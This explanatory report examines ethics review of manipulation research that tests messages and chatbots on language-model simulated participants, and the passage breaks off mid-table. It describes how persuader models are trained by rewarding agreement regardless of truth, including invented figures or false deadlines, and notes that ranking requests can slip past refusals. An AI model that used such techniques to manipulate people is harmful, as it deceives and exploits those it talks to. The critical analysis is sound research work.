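# Ethics Review of Manipulation Research That Uses AI-Simulated Participants

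## Simulated participants, manipulation research and ethics review

Persuasion research studies which messages change what people believe or do. For most of its history, researchers tested messages on volunteers, but since the early 2020s some have tested them on language models instead. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can answer questions in the manner of a retired nurse or a first-time voter. Ethics oversight developed around human volunteers, so a committee reviews a study before it begins, mainly for risks to the participants. A study without human participants may never be reviewed, even when it produces a message or chatbot that someone will later use on the public.

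### What a simulated participant is

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to respond as a person would in a study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher gives the model background characteristics (age, gender, education), describes an experimental condition, and asks how this type of person would respond. Researchers also call simulated participants AI surrogates, silicon samples or synthetic participants.

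Suppose a researcher tells a language model, "You are a 67-year-old retired bus driver in Spain with €40,000 in a savings account. Would you move half of it into an investment fund?" The model replies, "Probably not. I don't understand funds, and I want the money where I can see it." No real bus driver gave this answer, but the researcher can vary the age, job and balance, collect a thousand such replies in an afternoon, and treat them as a sample. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article in the forecasting newsletter Silver Bulletin, objects to treating them this way because a silicon sample only predicts what a poll would find, without gathering new information about what people think. The predictions are sometimes good, but *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) notes that their accuracy varies with the task, the population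 and the design of the simulation.

A digital twin is a simulated participant built from data about one particular real person. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) made both digital twins and plain simulated participants from the same people. The team, from the insurer AXA, Sciences Po and Stanford, used respondents to a European survey of people aged 50 and over. For the plain version, they gave the model seven facts about each respondent, such as country, income and marital status. For the twin, they gave it about 175 of the respondent's own answers. One twin prompt starts with a 58-year-old French woman who "sometimes" feels full of energy, and the model then has to predict how she would answer a new question. Unlike the bus driver's reply, this prediction can be checked against a real person's answer.

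Twins can draw on richer material than questionnaires. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the method, describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and put each transcript into the prompt for that person's simulation.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is anything one party does to change what another believes or does. An influence technique is a message, strategy or trained model meant to influence someone. Rational persuasion works by giving reasons, as when a financial adviser shows a retiree that her fund charges three times what a similar one does. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. For example, the adviser might invent a deadline to stop the retiree thinking it over.

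Those two cases are easy, but many others are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) sorts the rival definitions into three families and describes problems with each. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance because the target does not notice it. That covers subliminal advertising, if subliminal advertising works, but nagging and guilt trips are hard not to notice, and most people would still call them manipulative. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include graphic smoking warnings and even dressing up for a job interview. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which means getting the target to adopt a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. This definition also excludes nagging. A third group defines manipulation as pressure that falls short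 of coercion, which covers nagging and peer pressure but not a lie told without pressure. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover all of these, but it would not explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen, among others, gives up on necessary and sufficient conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, with clear cases at either end and no boundary between them.

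Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the survival framing has manipulated the patient.

Showing that the operation was a good idea would not settle the matter either. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since that would make well-meant manipulation blameless by definition. More of them think manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that some circumstances defeat or outweigh the presumption.

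Software makes it harder to decide whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out many versions of a page and keeps whichever produces more purchases or votes. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a salesman used them, although nobody chose them. One response is that manipulation never required intent, and another is that this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it. According to the entry, many readers will probably dislike both. A more promising suggestion is that the system manipulates if its designer took too little care over how it influences people.

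### What review boards do and why they exist

A review board is a committee that approves research on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB); elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. The board weighs the risks to participants and asks how the researchers will tell them about the study and get their agreement. Trott writes in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that boards typically allow outright deception only if it poses no physical or psychological risk, the research is valuable, and the researchers have a clear plan for telling participants the truth immediately afterwards.

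The ethics review system is a response to abuses. Nazi physicians experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the trials at Nuremberg produced a code that made voluntary consent a condition of research. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in the rural South for about forty years, and kept withholding treatment long after an effective one became generally available. Outrage over the study contributed to a 1974 federal law that created a national commission on research ethics. In April 1979 the commission published *The Belmont Report*, a short statement of three principles that American researchers still study before they may work with human subjects.

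Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to do so. In practice it requires informed consent, which the commission broke down into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A recruiter may encourage someone to join a study but may not unduly influence them. The commission had the same difficulty as the philosophers in separating the two, and conceded that nobody can say precisely where "justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

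Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. In practice it requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and the commission took a fairly wide view of both. It counted effects on families and on society at large, and wrote that society must recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge and new "social procedures" as well as their benefits. But it said that effects on the immediate subject will normally carry special weight. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy for social experimentation because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and it left the matter to a successor body.

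Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission's historical example is the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor patients on the wards served as research subjects and private patients received most of the improved care. In practice, the principle governs how researchers choose subjects. They should not pick people for being close at hand, or because illness or poverty makes them easy to manipulate.

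### The case for leaving people out

The most obvious reason to use models is that they cost less than human participants. Wang, Tang and He (2025), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, put the usual payment for a participant in Singapore at 10 to 30 Singapore dollars an hour, or 10,000 to 30,000 dollars for an hour with 1,000 people. Anthis and colleagues estimate that in 2024 a language model could generate as much data as most experiments collect for tens of dollars. Simulated participants also answer almost at once and do not tire of long questionnaires, and a researcher can ask a model to simulate types of people who rarely answer surveys. Many researchers want the models only to test a study before running it with real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), for example, presents a tool that generates 50 invented participants, each with a biography, to help researchers find confusing questions.

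The other reason is moral. Some experiments frighten, humiliate or distress their participants, and the usual example is the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. If a model can take the prisoner's place, no one has to suffer. *The Belmont Report* supports this reasoning, because it says that those assessing a study should ask whether it needs human subjects at all.

A researcher could then easily conclude that a study without participants raises no ethical problem and needs no review, since review exists to protect the people in a study. Few researchers make this argument explicitly, but similar reasoning is easy to find. Wang and colleagues compare older kinds of simulation with the new kind in a table, and rate the ethical concerns of the new kind as "low" because it works "without real-world involvement". The ethics statement of *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), a paper on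 testing business decisions against simulated customers, states that all the reported user responses are synthetic and otherwise deals only with the confidentiality of the partner companies' material.

The argument is sound for participants, since a simulated retiree, for example, has no savings to lose. Anthis and colleagues ask whether future "digital minds" might need ethics review for their own sake, but defending today's simulations doesn't require settling that question. However, research can also affect people who never take part in it, and the argument does not account for two groups of them.

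One group is the people whose data shaped the simulation. The 58-year-old in France answered a survey on health and ageing in 2021 or 2022, and a model now answers new questions in her place. Garzón and colleagues ran the model on local machines because respondents' information may not leave the survey's secure environment. Ethics committees had approved the survey, but Garzón and colleagues state that their reuse of it underwent no further ethical approval. The group also includes people who never answered a survey. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) builds simulated chief executives from the public communications of real ones.

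*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for psychologists, points out that traditional review looks for direct harm to individual subjects, whereas a simulation can misrepresent a whole population that nobody consulted. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models flattened some differences between subgroups, such as age and gender groups, and invented others. Its authors warn that unvalidated simulations could be used to avoid human participation. When simulations replace participants, people are spared the burden of a study but also lose the chance to contradict it.

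The remaining group is the people on whom someone later uses the technique. They are the reason for developing it, and they may far outnumber any sample of volunteers. They have usually not consented to anything, and at the time of the study nobody knows who they will be. Under the US federal rules, a human subject is, roughly, a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data, so a person can bear a risk that research created without being a subject of it. Such a person can be called a "non-subject". Supporters of simulation acknowledge the risk. Anthis and colleagues hold that simulation studies must still meet established standards such as Belmont's, and they list political messages that appear to come from real people among the possible misuses.

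### The pension case

The following invented case involves all three groups. A university team wants to know how a chatbot could get retired people to move their savings from bank accounts into investment funds. The motive can be respectable, since European governments with ageing populations are looking for ways to encourage private saving. The team creates several hundred simulated retirees and has the chatbot argue with them. After each round, the team adjusts the chatbot to favour whatever won agreement, until most of the simulated retirees say they will move their money. The chatbot is now what researchers call a persuader model, a language model prompted or trained to change the mind of whoever it talks to. The team publishes the chatbot with a paper. A firm that sells investment funds then downloads the chatbot and uses it on its customers.

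| Stage | What happens | Real people it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Build the simulation | The team writes prompts for the retirees, some from invented profiles and some from real survey answers | Survey respondents, through their data |
| Develop the technique | The team tunes the chatbot on the simulated retirees | Nobody directly |
| Test it on people | The team tries the chatbot on volunteers, or skips this and publishes anyway | Volunteers, if there are any |
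| Deploy it | The firm uses the chatbot on its customers | Customers |

Garzón and colleagues have already done something close to the first stage, building similar simulated savers to measure how closely they match real ones, not to persuade them. The models answered questions about interest and inflation correctly more often than real respondents did, and seldom answered "don't know". The simulated retirees used to tune a chatbot would therefore be unusually numerate if they were built this way.

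The case does not specify whether moving the money would suit any particular customer, or what the chatbot learned to say. It may have learned to explain fees clearly, or to mention a deadline that does not exist. The tuning rewarded agreement equally whether a simulated retiree agreed because of the fees or because of the false deadline. Unless someone on the team reads the transcripts, the firm will deploy the chatbot without anyone knowing which approach it learned.

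## How influence techniques are developed on simulated participants

The team in the pension case developed its chatbot by rewarding it whenever a simulated retiree agreed to move money. A simpler method, and the simplest of the three in use, is to score finished messages on simulated participants to find the best one. Researchers also run whole campaigns on simulated populations to see which campaign changes more minds.

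### Ranking messages by simulated response

Suppose a charity has written 40 subject lines for a fundraising email. It can describe a few dozen typical donors to a language model, ask how likely each donor would be to open the email with each subject line, and rank the subject lines by their average scores. It can then test the top five on real donors, or send the top one to everyone without testing it.

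*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether simulated readers could predict which headlines real readers clicked most. The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that used to show different readers different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. A panel of ten simulated readers, each with a demographic description, scored the headlines. In 188 tests with a clear winner, the panel picked the winner 39% of the time when it ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 42% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the prompt simply asked for a generic reader's reaction, the same models picked the winner 55% and 62% of the time, respectively. However, the panel did better than the generic prompt in a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts. Demographic detail can therefore make predictions worse, and a researcher who has only simulated answers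 cannot tell when this has happened.

Advertisers can also keep the message fixed and rank audiences. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) estimates how often people in different demographic groups would click on ads that have not yet run, and checks the estimates against real Google Ads data for five groups. An advertiser could use such estimates to decide where to spend its budget.

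In these examples a person writes the messages, but a program can do that too. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) describes a system that instructs an image generator to produce an ad, then shows the ad to 200 simulated people built from survey answers. They rate it from 1 to 5, and the system uses the average rating to revise its instruction and try again. The system gets no other feedback, so it would keep a misleading image that raised the average.

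*LLM-Auction* (2025) applies the same idea to ads inside chatbot answers, training the model that writes them on clicks from simulated users. The paper treats the simulated users as a sandbox and notes that the same system could train on real users' clicks once an operator has logs of them. The operator could then use the same method on the public by changing only the source of the clicks.

### Training a persuader model: PROBE-RPO

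Researchers can read a ranked message before anyone uses it, but a trained persuader model is harder to inspect because it writes new messages for each person it talks to. Researchers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In persuasion research, each attempt is a conversation with a simulated target, a participant whose mind the persuader model is supposed to change. The researchers supply the situations, the target and the scoring rule, but they do not have to supply persuasive messages because the model finds its own.

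A detailed example is PROBE-RPO, a training method from October 2026 that Liu, Shen and colleagues presented in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026). The paper lists clinical counselling and crisis de-escalation among the uses of persuasion. Each simulated target has a hidden psychological profile, which includes its reasons for resisting (such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed), its motivations, its level of trust in the persuader, and a secret.

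In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade Dr Marcus Webb, the 59-year-old head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. The protocol led to two complications last year, which the hospital reviewed but never disclosed, and he fears that a change would reopen the matter. The persuader model plays the medical officer. It is given the situation and its goal, but has to work out from the conversation why Dr Webb is resisting. Its strongest real argument, that the hospital needs the change for administrative reasons, makes him more resistant.

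The persuader model is rewarded both during the conversation and at the end. The final reward is highest if the target agrees without conditions, and a separate model raises or lowers it based on how well the persuader adapted to the target. During the conversation, the persuader is rewarded for making the target more receptive. To measure receptiveness, the training program asks the model playing the target a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is becoming more open to the proposal, and uses the probability that it would answer yes. The persuader never sees these questions. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only receptiveness, the persuader got full agreement in 19.2% of test conversations. It got full agreement in 35.8% when they rewarded only the result and adaptation, and in 52.5% when they rewarded all three.

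As in the pension case, none of this reward depends on telling the truth. A simulated target may ask for evidence, but it cannot look anything up, so an invented figure could work as well as a real one. The yes-or-no questions all count in the persuader's favour. Liu and colleagues point out that one could ask whether the target feels pressured and penalise the persuader for a yes, but they did not do so in any of their experiments.

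The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), small enough to run on a good laptop, and tested it on 120 new scenarios from healthcare, finance, work, education and personal relationships. It won full agreement in 52.5% of them, up from 5.0% before training. The best of five models without this training, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, won full agreement in 25.8%. The gap is narrower if conditional agreement also counts, with 73.3% for the trained model and 61.6% for Claude Haiku. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, and targets rejected the trained model slightly more often than they rejected Claude Haiku (9.2% against 6.7%). The trained model did best in finance and commerce, the field closest to the pension case, where it won full agreement in 68.4% of scenarios, although there were only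 19 of them.

The comparison with the five untrained models somewhat favours PROBE-RPO. None of them was a leading model by late 2026, and the persuader had trained against the same model that played the targets in the test. To find out how much this overlap mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 60 of the scenarios with two other models playing the targets. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in full agreement.

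| Model playing the target | PROBE-RPO persuades | GPT-5.6 Luna persuades | Claude Haiku 4.5 persuades | Qwen3-14B persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

PROBE-RPO did best against every target model, including the two it had not encountered before, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one model. But its success rate varied from 45% to 75% depending on which model simulated the same set of people. The kind of person who was hard to persuade also depended on the model. For people whose position was tied to their identity, PROBE-RPO won full agreement 65% of the time when Qwen simulated them and 30% when Claude Haiku did. These groups are small, but the choice of model should not matter much if the simulated people are good stand-ins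 for real ones.

The 52.5% is PROBE-RPO's success rate against language models that were following written instructions about when to give in. Liu and colleagues did not test PROBE-RPO on humans, and no group of people checked whether the profiles were realistic.

### What other training studies reward

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a simpler setting based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing which information to reveal. The simulated receiver rates its position on a claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the sender's reward is the number of points it moves the receiver in the desired direction. Training raised the average gain of a three-billion-parameter sender over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points against the receiver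 it had trained on. With the same training method, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against one receiver it had not trained on and from 0.80 to 0.86 against another.

The technique therefore carried over to new receivers here too, but the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the sender moved one receiver more than six times as far as another. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade these people.

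Fundraising is a more obviously benign aim. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a dialogue system to solicit donations for Save the Children. The three researchers, who work at KDDI Research, part of a Japanese telecoms group, began with 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another to donate, and generated 1,000 more with simulated donors. After each exchange, the system estimates the donor's personality as a list of 81 numbers and uses that estimate to choose its next strategy. Training rewards the system for agreement and larger donations, and penalizes it if the donor has a change of mind.

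Zeng and colleagues evaluated the system without real donors, using prediction models to estimate how much agreement and money each conversation would have produced. The versions that took account of personality generally scored better, but the prediction models were weak. The donation model explained about 16% of the variation in actual donations, and the agreement model explained about 1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A persuader that raises its predicted agreement score may therefore be no better at getting real people to agree.

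*MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sales system that the Chinese internet company Baidu developed on simulated customers and used on real ones. Each simulated customer has a job, an income, a family and a personality based on a star sign or Myers-Briggs type. One model tries to sell them something, and another analyzes the conversations and rewrites the sales instructions. After two rounds, the success rate for simulated insurance sales rose from 12.5% to 25%. Baidu then trains smaller models on the conversations, which produces a persuader model without reinforcement learning.

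Baidu trained a voice model in this way and used it to market insurance to real people. In a sample of 80,000, the conversion rate was 2.24%, compared with 1.83% for the previous system, an increase of 22%, or about four more conversions per thousand people. It's hard to say how much of the increase came from the simulated customers, because the previous system was a text-based agent with a speech synthesiser, while the new one processed speech directly. People may have found it more pleasant to talk to. Still, the case closely resembles the pension example, with insurance in place of investment funds.

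*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coach for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor helps clients voice their own reasons for changing a habit. A judge model scores the coach's replies for empathy and for how well they handle the client's reasons for and against change, rather than for getting the client to agree. Arguing with the client or giving unrequested advice counts as poor practice. The simulated client trains at the same time and learns to be more difficult as the coach improves. In blind comparisons, human judges largely agreed with the judge model about which coaching was better.

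A pushy coach would score badly under this system even if the client gave in, whereas PROBE-RPO scores highest when the person fully agrees. But someone could keep the difficult simulated clients, replace the judge's criteria with a completed sale, and train a sales model with much the same setup. To learn what a persuader model has been taught, a reviewer would need to look at what its training rewarded. Its stated purpose is less informative, since the charity fundraiser and the insurance seller were both developed to get people to say yes.

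### Comparing campaigns on simulated populations

A persuader model talks to one target at a time, but political and commercial campaigns also spread from person to person. To study this, researchers connect many simulated participants in a social network, run a campaign on them, and compare the result with a run that has a different campaign or none. They usually vary the wording, timing or audience themselves, rather than having a program optimise the campaign, to estimate which version influences the population more.

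In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) recreated a Facebook experiment on 61 million people that tested messages encouraging users to vote. Their simulated citizens have demographic characteristics drawn from the US census and connections copied from a real Twitter network. As in the original, messages with a social element raised turnout more than purely informational ones, and the effect spread to others in the network. This is encouraging, but the original experiment is so well known that its results may have been in the models' training data, so predicting the results of an unpublished experiment would be a harder test.

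Opinions in simulated populations can also shift without a campaign to influence them. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two campaigns with equal messaging budgets argue for and against a claim in networks of simulated people. They tested whether campaigns should use their budgets early, late or evenly, and found that the best schedule depended on the opponent's. When they ran each population without any campaign, opinions still shifted, and for some claims this drift accounted for a sizeable part of the campaign's apparent effect.

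Once Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift, the remaining changes depended more on how well the evidence supported the claim than on which side was campaigning. The models writing the campaign messages did not always argue for their assigned side, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. In a pilot where the simulated citizens could choose their starting opinions, all of them started out neutral, so Nasim and Fay had to assign them opinions. A campaign that does well on such a population may succeed because of these tendencies, which people do not necessarily share.

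The largest of these simulations, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), models covert influence on a social media platform with up to 100,000 agents. Some accounts belong to hidden operators who work together to change the beliefs of the rest, who are ordinary "civilians". The purpose is defensive. Coordinated campaigns are hard to study because platforms restrict access to their data, whereas the simulation records which post reached which civilian and what happened next. However, the researchers decide in advance how far a post can move a civilian's beliefs, using a rule that takes another model's assessment of the post as input. The size of the measured effect depends partly on that rule, and Olejnik and colleagues state that the effect is not an estimate of real-world persuasion.

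Simulations built for other purposes can also be useful for planning campaigns. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) released an open-source platform for social science in general, with case studies that include segregation in Chicago, drug procurement and competition between car brands in Germany. A researcher can pause a simulated society at any point, change something, and compare what follows with an unchanged copy. This method could help a health ministry compare two vaccination campaigns, or help someone else compare two rumours about the vaccine.

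## Whether techniques developed in simulation work on people

A campaign that changes many minds in a simulated population may change few in a real one. The degree to which a technique's effect carries over from simulated participants to real ones is called transfer to people, and it affects how much oversight the simulated stage needs. If nothing transferred, the chatbot that the firm downloaded in the pension case would not have worked on customers, and the danger would begin only when somebody improved it on real customers. If most of the effect transferred, the university team would have finished the hazardous part of the work before any customer or volunteer talked to the chatbot.

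The evidence varies by technique. Language models are fairly good at predicting which finished messages will work better on average, but much worse at predicting how a particular person will respond. There is little direct evidence on whether persuader models trained in simulation work on people.

### Predicting the results of experiments

One way to measure transfer is to repeat past human experiments on simulated participants and compare the results. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a large comparison of this kind, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature*. Her team collected 70 survey experiments on almost 120,000 Americans. Together, the experiments contained 469 effects, which are the differences that a message or other treatment made to people's answers. The team gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions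 of hypothetical respondents together with the messages and questions, and asked how those people would respond.

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hullman and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the study under co-author Hewitt's name, put the correlation (*r*) at roughly 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in a linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. GPT-4 could have read some of the results during training, but the correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted before its training data ended. However, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

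*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments on three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3). The correlation here was lower, at roughly 0.5. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the simulated effects were two to three times too large. The models did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics.

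The models also produced many false positives, finding a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original experiment had found none. Cui and colleagues note that simulated answers are less noisy than human ones, so small differences are easier to detect, but they also warn that the models may overestimate effects. Either way, someone who tests a useless message on simulated participants will probably get a positive result. A simulated success is therefore weak evidence that a message works at all, even if the simulation is good at ranking messages.

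Simulated participants are even less reliable for interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a message might persuade older readers but annoy younger ones. The models reproduced 46% to 63% of these effects, so simulation is a less reliable guide for a campaigner choosing different messages for different groups than for one choosing a single message for everyone.

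Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley argues that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set, so safeguards may need to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing. Ranking requests are harder to block than obviously harmful ones, because a health agency trying to find the most damaging rumours would make the same request.

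### How much a simulated ranking is worth

Suppose the firm in the pension case has written 100 messages to its customers. The share of customers who would move their savings varies across messages with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of one percentage point. The firm cannot observe these true rates, so it scores every message on simulated customers and sends the highest-scoring one. How much better will that message be than an average one?

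If the predicted and true effects are roughly normally distributed together, the expected gain is

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *m* is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, *k* being the number of messages. A message whose predicted effect is *z* standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. Choosing the best-looking of *k* messages makes *z* equal to *m* on average, and *m* is about 2.5 for 100 messages. The table shows the gain in percentage points when *s* is one point.

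| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Best of 10 messages | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.85 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 2.76 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If the firm has 100,000 customers and the correlation between simulated and real effects is 0.5, the message that ranks best of 100 in simulation would get about 1,250 more of them to move their savings than an average message would. With a correlation of 0.85, it would get about 2,130 more. To match that with a correlation of 0.5, the firm would need to choose from roughly 50,000 messages. Simulated effects are too large, but this doesn't affect the choice, because doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

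Neither correlation necessarily applies to this firm, though, because both compare effects across studies of different topics. People hold some opinions loosely and others firmly, and a model can get a high correlation just by predicting which are which. Suppose the average effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of two points, and messages on the same topic vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. A model that predicts every topic's average perfectly but cannot tell two messages on the same topic apart would have an overall correlation of 2/√5, or about 0.89, but a correlation of zero within any one topic. The firm's messages are all about pensions, so this model would not help it choose between them.

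Real models probably fall between these extremes. Ashokkumar's team also tried to predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour. This task is closer to the firm's problem, and the correlations were lower, although still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In Maiorano's headline test, where the headlines in each comparison described the same story, the best simulated reader picked the winner 62% of the time.

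Messages on one subject may also differ by only a few words, and models handle such differences badly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes tests in which slightly rewording a question greatly changed its meaning. The models' answers then diverged from people's, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on responses from psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new questions. The paper recommends checking models against human responses for every new application.

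The correlation for competing messages on one subject is therefore probably well below 0.85, and their true effects are probably closer together, which reduces the gain further. But a small gain can matter when the audience is large. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the firm could use a few thousand simulated answers to get about 500 more customers to move their savings.

### Predicting particular people

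The firm might prefer to send each customer a different message. It could build a digital twin of each customer, try several messages on the twin, and send the customer whichever worked best. This requires predicting how one person differs from another, which is harder than predicting an average.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how closely digital twins' answers match those of the people they simulate. The twins simulated Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, asked their twins the same questions, and compared the answers. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study.

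For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated how close the twins' answers were to their human counterparts' answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too. They then repeated the test with less information about each person.

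| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than the 63% that random answers get. Adding hundreds of answers about each person did not significantly improve accuracy over using 14 demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

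The project that used two-hour interviews reported much better results. Peng and colleagues note that it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas they calculated it across people for each question. A twin can do well across questions just by predicting which statements most people agree with, just as a model can do well across experiments by predicting which subjects people are flexible about. The correlation across people is the one that matters for tailoring a message to one customer.

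*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported that digital twins still did not replicate the views of the people they modelled. The Pew Research Center studied simulated survey respondents more generally. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) explains that these respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. An advertiser who relied on them would probably overestimate the benefit of sending different messages to men and women, or to young and old.

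Simulation can also make a manipulative technique look weaker than it is, because twins may lack the weaknesses that manipulation exploits. Peng and colleagues identified "hyper-rationality" as one of five distortions in twins, and the simulated savers built by Garzón and colleagues knew more about interest and inflation than real ones. A false deadline that would rush a real retiree into a decision may do nothing to a simulated one, and a developer could then conclude that a manipulative message is harmless.

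### Persuading people in conversation

A chatbot can change its argument from one message to the next, so a good simulated target has to respond like a person throughout a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Using a platform called PersuasionTrace, they recorded OpenAI's GPT-5 trying to persuade 255 volunteers in the United States, in one conversation each.

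Each volunteer first rated a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, over four turns in most versions of the experiment, and the volunteer rated the claim again after each of its messages. Some volunteers discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and others talked to the model aloud. In all these versions, GPT-5 changed people's ratings more than a control conversation about another topic did.

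In an analysis of 84 conversations, about half the volunteers changed their ratings by only about 4 points on average. The others' ratings changed by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly reversed. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes, but that analysis included only 32 people.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the volunteers with three kinds of simulated target. The first, the plain target, is a language model told to play someone with a given starting opinion. The second has the same prompt plus a description of how the relevant beliefs depend on each other. The third, which Moore and colleagues designed, stores its beliefs outside the language model in a Bayesian network, which links them by probabilities. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention spans should also become somewhat more likely to believe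 that social media make people stupid.

The structured target processes each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and rates how relevant each one is to the target's beliefs and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probability of the relevant beliefs. The size of the change depends on the claim's relevance and on which kind of appeal this target is susceptible to.
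3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how human the target seemed, from 0 to 100, in 50 conversations with each kind of target and 50 with real people. They also compared five leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated the claim it was supposed to argue for. For the claim about social media, for example, it wrote each time that the proposition was true and then restated it.

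| Target | Human-likeness | Gap between arguing for and against a claim | Rank of the repeating persuader out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | not measured | not tested |
| Structured target | 81.3 | 0.077 | 6th |
| Plain target | 64.7 | 0.154 | 2nd |
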